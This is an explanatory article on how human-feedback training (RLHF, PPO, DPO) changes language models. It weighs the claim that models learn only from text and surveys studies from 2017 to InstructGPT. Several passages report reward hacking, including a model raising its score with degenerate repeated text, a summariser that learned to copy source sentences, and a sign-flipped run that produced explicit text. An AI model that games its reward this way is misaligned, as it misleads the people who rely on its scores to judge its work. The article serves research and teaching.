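# Training Language Models on Human Feedback, and the Claim That They Learn Only from Text

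## What does it mean to say that a language model learns only from text?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first and largest stage, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the program to better predict the text in an enormous collection. All later training is called post-training. Since about 2019, post-training has often included people's judgements of the model's own output. A person compares two answers and marks the better one, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

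People still often describe language models as learning only from text. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the usual version in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which is that models, unlike humans, learn language from text without any direct contact with the world. Whether that is true depends on which model the speaker means and on what "learns only from text" is supposed to rule out.

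### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 splits into three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In another of the paper's examples, a trained model might give "mat" the highest probability after "The cat is on the".

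Training measures how bad a prediction was with a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose the next token is "mat" and the model assigned it a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the model had assigned it only 0.001, the loss would have been 6.91, and if it had assigned it 1, the loss would have been zero. The training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Next time the model might assign "mat" a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8.

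For a whole passage the losses add up. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) sets out, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(t_1, \ldots, t_L) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p(t_l \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{l-1})$$

If the model gives the full stop after "mat" a probability of 0.50, the two tokens together have a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and a loss of 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30.

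This formula has no term for truth. If a web page in the collection contains a false sentence, giving it a higher probability lowers the loss, just as it would for a true one. Millière and Buckner make the same point about usefulness and offensiveness, arguing that next-token prediction leaves out the ordinary goals people have when they use language.

### Why a base model continues a question

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. When a user types in a question, the model outputs a likely continuation of that text. The continuation may not be an answer, because questions in real documents are also followed by other things, such as a set of options on an exam paper or the next entry in a list of essay topics.

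*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. The paper includes examples of the original GPT-3's outputs. When the researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. When they gave it a short computer program and asked what a certain list in the program was for, it produced four options lettered A to D, without indicating which was right. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select among the outputs, and GPT-3 answers the question about the program roughly half the time.

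Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might discuss the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because, in Leike's words, it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

A useless reply from a base model is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Users could get useful answers from GPT-3 by writing prompts that the answer would naturally continue, for instance by putting several questions with their answers before their own question. A base model hasn't been trained to give the answer when somebody simply asks.

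### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text is not enough. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. This conclusion depends heavily on how they define "form" and "meaning".

Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller call a speaker's purpose the communicative intent, which might be to pass on information, get someone to do something or be sociable. They define meaning as the set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i*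 from *e*. They distinguish communicative intent from conventional meaning, which stays the same across occasions. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", a listener who knows the conventional meaning of the name still has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. But conventional meaning also relates form to something outside language, since it must be possible to test a sentence for truth against some state of the world.

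In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A very accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

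O may go undetected in small talk, because chat about the day only needs to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope and could not pick either out from a row of objects. It can only reply with something B used to write after similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but then A has supplied all the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O fails here because the task requires a map from words to real things, and O has only learned which words go with which other words. They tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and one of its continuations recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

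The story contains a prediction about behaviour as well as a thesis about meaning, and the prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their retelling the castaways may never notice the switch. Someone who accepts the thesis can still say that A does all the interpreting but now has better replies to interpret.

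Bender and Koller argue that no amount of extra text would help the octopus. They also don't accept the comparison with children, who supposedly pick up language just by hearing it. They cite an experiment in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

Bender and Koller's conclusion applies to training on form alone, a condition readers often forget. They allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning from data that ties form to something else, to the extent that the data represents speakers' intents. Their examples are photographs paired with text, and records of dialogues with notes on whether the communication succeeded, including signals such as eye gaze. They exempt models later trained on reading-comprehension tests, because those tests specify how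 pieces of text relate in meaning. They also argue that a model that had seen only programs could not learn what the programs do, but that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs and would give a learner equipped to recognise them something beyond form. They do not discuss human ratings of a model's answers. Their argument cannot simply carry over to models trained on feedback, because a rating somewhat resembles a note on whether communication succeeded.

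### Three claims in one sentence

Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only on the task of predicting strings. That definition settles two things at once, what goes into the model and what corrects it, and their conclusion about meaning then follows from both. In everyday use all of this gets compressed into "models learn only from text". The sentence can make three different claims:

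- The claim about data: all of a model's training material is text.
- The claim about the signal: the only thing that corrects a model is how well it predicts text.
- The claim about meaning: because a model learns from text alone, its words have no connection of their own to the world.

Models trained on video show that the claim about data is false. *Emu3.5* (2025), from a team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, describes a model pretrained on more than ten trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. Throughout pretraining the correction still came from next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning came only afterwards. Some of those tokens encode parts of pictures, so a strict reader may not count this as predicting *text*. If a developer showed a model the same videos but counted only the words towards the loss, the claim about the signal would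 be strictly true and the claim about data would still be false. Some developers change both the data and the signal. For example, the model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) has the usual loss for words and a separate squared-error loss for images.

Adding pictures to the training data does not settle the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller imagine a system that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. They expect it to fail if shown a photograph and asked how many of the dogs are jumping. Matched frames and transcripts are a better case because they supply a link. Even so, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that taking in images as well as text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer.

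InstructGPT is a counterexample to the claim about the signal. In the last stage of its training, the model wrote answers to prompts, and a second model, fitted to people's rankings, scored each answer. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely. No document supplied a correct next token, so the score did not measure how well the model predicted text. (In an earlier stage, GPT-3 imitated answers written by people, which was still ordinary prediction, so not all post-training is a counterexample.) The claim about data still holds, because everything the model read or wrote was text. The score was never part of its input and only determined how the parameters changed. Even if a judge would have liked an answer, that does not show that the words in it refer to anything.

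The claim about meaning could be false even if the other two are true. Suppose a base model has an internal state that responds to some feature of the world, that the model uses to produce its output, and that training preserved because the state tracked that feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining alone may produce such states in limited domains. If they are right about even one text-only base model, some of that model's words are connected to the world, although it was trained only on text and corrected only by its prediction errors.

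The claim about meaning is that a language model's words have no connection of their own to anything because the model learns from text alone. Adding video or human ratings to the training makes that premise false, so the conclusion loses its support. The conclusion may still be true, since a model could learn from films and from thousands of judges and still produce words with no such connection. Someone who wants to show that the connection exists has to describe it.

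Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for, such as the connection between the word "Paris" and the city. Conversational grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call communicative grounding, is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what the other person meant.

In its simple form, the claim that language models learn only from text describes base models. When Bender and Koller wrote, string prediction was a fair description of how GPT-2 had learned. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, observe that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, since post-training routinely adds information from outside the text, most prominently human preference judgements. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable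 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, and the company engages workers through outside platforms for tasks that include choosing between answers.

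## How does a person's judgement change a model?

Explanations of RLHF still usually start with the training of InstructGPT. The model first learned to imitate people's answers, and then went through reinforcement learning on the scores of a second model, the reward model. Lambert (2026) calls this the canonical recipe in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although developers now use many more stages.

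### From writing answers to comparing them

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Training on demonstrations usually applies the next-token loss only to the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to predict users' questions.

Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone or creativity are hard to express as a single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from ChatGPT and one from Claude. Neither poem is the correct answer, but a reader can still prefer one.

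Imitating people well is also different from writing what people like. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, meaning they got worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen. The team still trained for 16 passes, because labellers preferred the answers of models that had trained longer.

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, because a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the next step, OpenAI's team sampled between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked a labeller to rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Labellers had detailed written instructions, but any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time.

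As Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, the "chosen" answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives the judge saw, and all of the answers, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

### Turning choices into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and the reward model provides it. Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of the language model. They replace the last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, *r*. They then train the reward model on the judges' choices.

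Because judges disagree, the reward model predicts how likely a judge is to prefer one answer to another. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. For example, if the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.

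The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss. If the judge chose A, the rewards might move to 1.3 for A and 0.3 for B, which raises the predicted probability of A to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31. The loss measures prediction error, as in pretraining, but here the model predicts a person's choice.

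The prediction and the loss depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction and loss as rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 1.2 does not mean that an answer is true, or even good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also uses one reward scale for all judges. Suppose two-thirds of the labellers always prefer the shorter of two answers and the rest always prefer the longer. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices will learn a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, in favour of the shorter answer. It would learn the same gap if every labeller preferred the shorter answer two times out of three. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between judges can bias the rewards. They describe alternatives that estimate each judge's reliability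 or fit separate rewards for different people, but these raise the question of whose preferences the model should follow.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

Once the reward model is ready, training can continue without a person reading each answer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used the reward model's scores to adjust the language model's parameters.

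In PPO, an extra network called the value function estimates at each point in the answer how much reward is likely to follow. If the reward is higher than the estimate, PPO makes the tokens in that answer more likely, and if the reward is lower, PPO makes them less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote the answer gets no further upward push from that batch once its probability has passed 0.24. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats.

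The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation of the judges. A language model trained purely to raise its score can end up with text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters among the signs that this optimisation has gone wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

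$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The first term is the expected reward. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over answers the model in training writes. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the model in training gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the frozen copy. β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

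Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and β is 1. Answer A has a starting probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, while B has a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2. If the model doesn't change, its expected reward is 0.2 and there is no penalty, so the objective is 0.2. If it always gives B, its expected reward is 2 but the penalty is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, so the objective is −0.30, which is worse than if the model hadn't changed.

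The best policy lies in between, and there is an exact formula for it:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then divides by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, A gets 0.9 × e^0 = 0.90 and B gets 0.1 × e^2 = 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The objective is now 0.49, the highest possible value. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, B gets 0.1 × e^4 = 5.46, and the probabilities become 0.14 for A and 0.86 for B.

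An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however large its reward is. Language models don't normally give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but very unlikely answers face nearly the same obstacle. An answer that starts at one in a billion needs an advantage in reward/β of about 21 to draw level with an answer that starts near certainty. In practice the model would also have to write that answer at least once during training before the reward model could score it. (The formula concerns the probabilities of whole answers, so it doesn't by itself settle whether feedback can teach a model new abilities.)

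Reinforcement learning had made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard language tasks, so for the final models the team added a term to the training objective that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text. These models were trained on scores derived from human judgements and on next-token prediction at the same time.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

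$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π\* turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

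$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{chosen}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen}|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{rejected}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected}|x)}\right)$$

In the two-answer example, with β = 1, the probability of B rose from 0.10 to 0.45, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.5. The probability of A fell from 0.90 to 0.55, which gives −0.5. The difference is 2, the same as the gap between the original rewards. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can therefore calculate how much higher the reward was for one answer than for another.

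At the start of DPO, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The pairs the model gets wrong produce the largest updates.

DPO is much easier to run than PPO because the model doesn't have to generate text during training. According to Lambert, several comparisons have found reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but many leading developers use DPO because it is simple. DPO still assumes that a single scale of rewards explains the judges' choices. Liu and colleagues consider a separate reward model safer when preference data is scarce or when that assumption may be wrong.

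### Choices, rankings, scores and comments

A judge can express an opinion in several ways, and the form affects how much of the opinion reaches the model.

| Form of feedback | What the judge does | How developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks the better of two answers | As one pair, for a reward model or DPO |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | As all the pairs that the order implies |
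| Score | Rates an answer, for instance from 1 to 5 | Usually by pairing a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one |
| Thumbs up or down | Marks a single answer as good or bad | For evaluation, or with methods that don't need pairs |
| Written comment | Explains what is wrong with an answer | By having a model revise the answer, then imitating the revision |

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of four carries up to 4.6 bits. Scores and scales can also record how strongly a judge prefers an answer, but developers usually discard that detail. Meta used it for its Llama 2 models by training the reward model to score two answers further apart when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

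Written comments contain far more information. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues showed annotators a model's summary of a Reddit post and asked them to describe its most important shortcoming. An OpenAI model then wrote five revisions based on the comment. The same model estimated how well each revision incorporated the comment, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the one it scored highest.

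With 5,000 training examples, the comment-trained model produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31% of the time. The figure was 29% for a model trained directly on human-written summaries, a small difference given standard errors of 1.7 points on each. The highest figure, 51%, came from combining comments and choices, with a reward model trained on choices picking the best of 64 summaries from the comment-trained model.

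The comments account for only part of the improvement in the summaries. Evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 64% of the time when the model had seen a comment, and 59% of the time when it had not. The method also needs a capable model. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

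Here the person's comment helps to produce a better summary, and GPT-3 then learns to predict that summary token by token, as in ordinary training. A choice between two answers contains much less information than a comment, but training on it with a reward model or DPO changes the model in a way that next-token prediction does not.

### How interactive the training is

Training is interactive to the extent that a model's behaviour affects the judgements it learns from. Training on demonstrations is not interactive, because the labeller writes an answer without reacting to the model's answer, and the same demonstration could train any model.

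Preference data can be more interactive because the judge may be reading the model's own answers. Lambert describes such data as "on-policy" when the answers come from the current family of models. Models have different habits, so judgements of another model's answers may not cover the mistakes that matter for the model being trained.

InstructGPT's training was partly interactive. Ouyang and colleagues explain that developers can repeatedly collect new rankings of the latest model's answers and train a new reward model on them. In practice, most of their comparisons were between answers from models trained only on demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new answers, but the reward model scored them based on human judgements that had already been collected. If the language model began to write in a way the labellers had never seen, the reward model would still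 score its answers, and no person would check those scores.

Online feedback consists of judgements of the current model's answers, collected during training. Offline feedback comes from a fixed, earlier collection. Many arrangements fall in between. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers human preferences in weekly batches for six weeks, and Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. In online versions of DPO, the current model writes new answers during training. Some of these versions use a reward model to label the new answers, so the labels keep up with the model without including any new human judgements.

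Chat applications also collect judgements from their users, sometimes by showing two answers and asking which is better, or by putting thumbs up and down buttons next to an answer. These users know why they asked the question, whereas InstructGPT's labellers usually had to work out a customer's intention from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers could get it wrong. Some companies use these votes only to compare models. When a vote does enter training, it affects a future model, so a user who gives a thumbs down and sees a better reply a moment later has not retrained the model.

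### Is a preference label just more data?

By the time training starts, a preference is a record in a file, with a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which one the judge chose. Someone who thinks that models learn only from text could say that developers have simply added another dataset. The reward model that Scheurer and colleagues used strengthens this objection, because it learned the judges' choices by predicting text. They trained it to predict "Yes" or "No" after a question about whether a summary was excellent.

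The objection is right about how the preference is stored, but the claim about the signal is still wrong, because the mark determines which way the model moves. If somebody swapped every mark in the file, the answers would stay the same, so a model learning to predict them would change exactly as before. But DPO would push the model in the opposite direction on each pair, and a reward model would learn the opposite preference.

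In DPO, the judge's mark often does more than pick which answer the model should copy, though a defender of the claim could reply that this is all it does. The loss depends only on the chosen answer's position relative to the rejected one, and Lambert notes that training can reduce the probability of both. For example, if both answers start at a probability of 0.010, and the chosen one falls to 0.008 while the rejected one falls to 0.002, the DPO loss at β = 1 improves from 0.69 to 0.22. But the model is now less likely to write the answer the judge preferred, and the next-token loss on that answer has risen from 4.61 to 4.83.

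When people judge a model's own answers, their feedback also depends on what that model wrote, whereas a web page is the same whichever model trains on it. If the model invents references, labellers can mark it down for that, and if it stops, they will find something else to compare.

Some methods have only one of these features. In rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. The reward model scores the model's own output, but the update is ordinary next-token prediction. In offline DPO on other models' answers, the update is not imitation, but no one has judged anything the model wrote.

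In the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected ones came from a version with 0.6 billion. An answer counted as better because it came from the bigger model. A dataset like this could exist before the model that trains on it, and its contents don't depend on which model that is. It is much closer to "one more piece of data" than a labeller's ranking of InstructGPT's own answers was, although training on it still pushes the model away from the rejected answers as well as towards the chosen ones.

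Researchers disagree about how much is lost when a model trains on answers it didn't write. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, concluded in 2024 that some of the answers in each dataset should come from the model in training. Later work on Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 supports a different view, that the contrast between the better and worse answers matters more than who wrote them. The strongest evidence for using a model's own answers comes from research on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose experiments Lambert describes, found that models forget less of what they could already do when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than by imitation. Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways: it uses the model's own answers, and it pushes the model away from bad ones. The researchers tested these features separately and found that using the model's own answers accounted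 for the whole difference in forgetting.

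## What did the experiments from summarisation to InstructGPT find?

Researchers developed the method behind InstructGPT over about five years. They first trained simulated robots and game-playing programs, then simple dialogue systems and summarisers, and finally a model for customers' open-ended requests. The later studies compared models trained on human judgements with similar models that had only learned to imitate text, so they give some idea of what the judgements added.

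### Robots, games and early chatbots

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward that depends on the results. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues addressed this problem by asking people which of two attempts looked better.

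Their programs played Atari games and controlled simulated robots without seeing the official reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the program trained on its predictions. As training continued, the contractors judged new clips of the program's latest behaviour. The researchers found that collecting comparisons during training prevented the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

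The contractors made 700 comparisons for each of the robot tasks, spending three to five seconds on each comparison, and judged less than 1% of what the programs did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. The programs had no examples to imitate, so the whole goal came from the judges. The judges only had to recognise a better attempt, and didn't need to be able to do a backflip or even describe one precisely.

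Work on dialogue had started slightly earlier. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, trained a bot to answer a teacher's questions about a short story or a set of facts. The teacher responded to the bot's answers with numerical rewards or with comments in ordinary language. Some of the teachers were simulated, which made the experiments easy to repeat, and others were people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li explains the motivation: people learn language by communicating, not from labelled datasets. The teachers supplied reactions to the bot's own mistakes, which a fixed set of questions and answers could not contain. (Comments are also text, so a bot that learned from them would still fit the claim about data.)

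In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for feedback in a fixed batch of past conversations between people and dialogue systems, from which they calculated several different rewards. Learning from such a batch is difficult because most reinforcement learning systems need to try things out as they train. The team developed an algorithm that could learn without doing so, and it did significantly better than earlier methods of the same kind when people chatted live with the resulting systems.

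A model trained only to predict those old conversations would learn to imitate the bad replies as well as the good ones. The people in the conversations gave evidence of which replies had gone well, and the rewards let a model learn from that evidence. OpenAI's researchers later followed Jaques and colleagues in using a KL penalty.

### Happy endings and copied sentences

Summarisation suits this kind of training because a text can have many good summaries. Researchers had often measured summaries with ROUGE, a score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) instead fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, so that a summary could score well without matching anyone's wording. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on this reward to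 those of a model trained to score well on ROUGE.

In the same month, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model, PPO and the KL penalty. In their two simpler tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

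Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices did no better. The team also tried taking rewards from a classifier that had learned to tell positive text from negative using Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time, so their idea of a happy continuation included something that the reviews had not captured.

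The model learned to write fluently in pretraining, and the human judgements then changed its style. Ziegler and colleagues asked the judges only about style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model learned to produce strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which earned a high reward for happiness.

A programming error showed that the direction of training depended completely on the sign of the reward. The bug reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model trained towards the continuations that labellers would like least while still writing natural English. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and only noticed when it had finished.

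Summarisation was harder. The team collected 60,000 human choices for each of two datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The results looked excellent, with labellers preferring the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts.

These figures were suspiciously high because the model mostly copied. In its summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles came straight from the source text. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, which used the first three sentences of the text as the summary. They chose it over the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% of the time on news.

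Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found that the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19. It paraphrased more but often swapped names or mixed sentences together.

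Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were only checking whether a summary was copied, because this is a quick way to confirm its accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries or continuations, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. The model learned the labellers' preference for statements that the source supports, which imitation training had largely failed to produce, but it also learned their unintended shortcut of favouring copied text.

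The study also compared online feedback, where the team retrained the reward model 19 times as new judgements came in, with offline feedback, which used only judgements of the original model's output. The two versions did equally well on the two style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the detailed results (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). This is modest evidence, because training runs varied a lot. In the same set of evaluations, a model trained on 60,000 judgements of Reddit summaries lost to one trained on 30,000.

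Online collection also made quality control worse. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's judgements had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting feedback in batches, with time to check each batch before training on it. They noted that Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for dialogue.

### Better judges, better summaries

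OpenAI took this advice in its next study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and worked much more closely with the labellers. New labellers went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers would have chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the weakest labellers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

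The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They kept only posts whose human-written summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, so that length would have less influence on the results. The supervised models learned by imitating those human-written summaries. The feedback models started from a supervised model and then trained on the comparisons.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. Part of its advantage came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. They gave 45% of its summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of the same-sized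 supervised model's.

The limits of imitation help to explain this result. The human-written summaries came from whoever had posted on Reddit, so a model that learns to predict them has to give some probability to poor ones too. The labellers supplied information about which summaries were good, rather than just likely.

Stiennon and colleagues checked whether the model's own probabilities could have made that distinction. In pairs of summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the summary to which a supervised model gave the higher probability was the labellers' choice 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The reward model matched their choice 62% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other on these difficult pairs. For summaries by a small supervised model, probability matched the labellers' choice 62% of the time and the reward model matched it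 71% of the time. Prediction therefore captured some of what people wanted, but it did not help choose between summaries that were already good.

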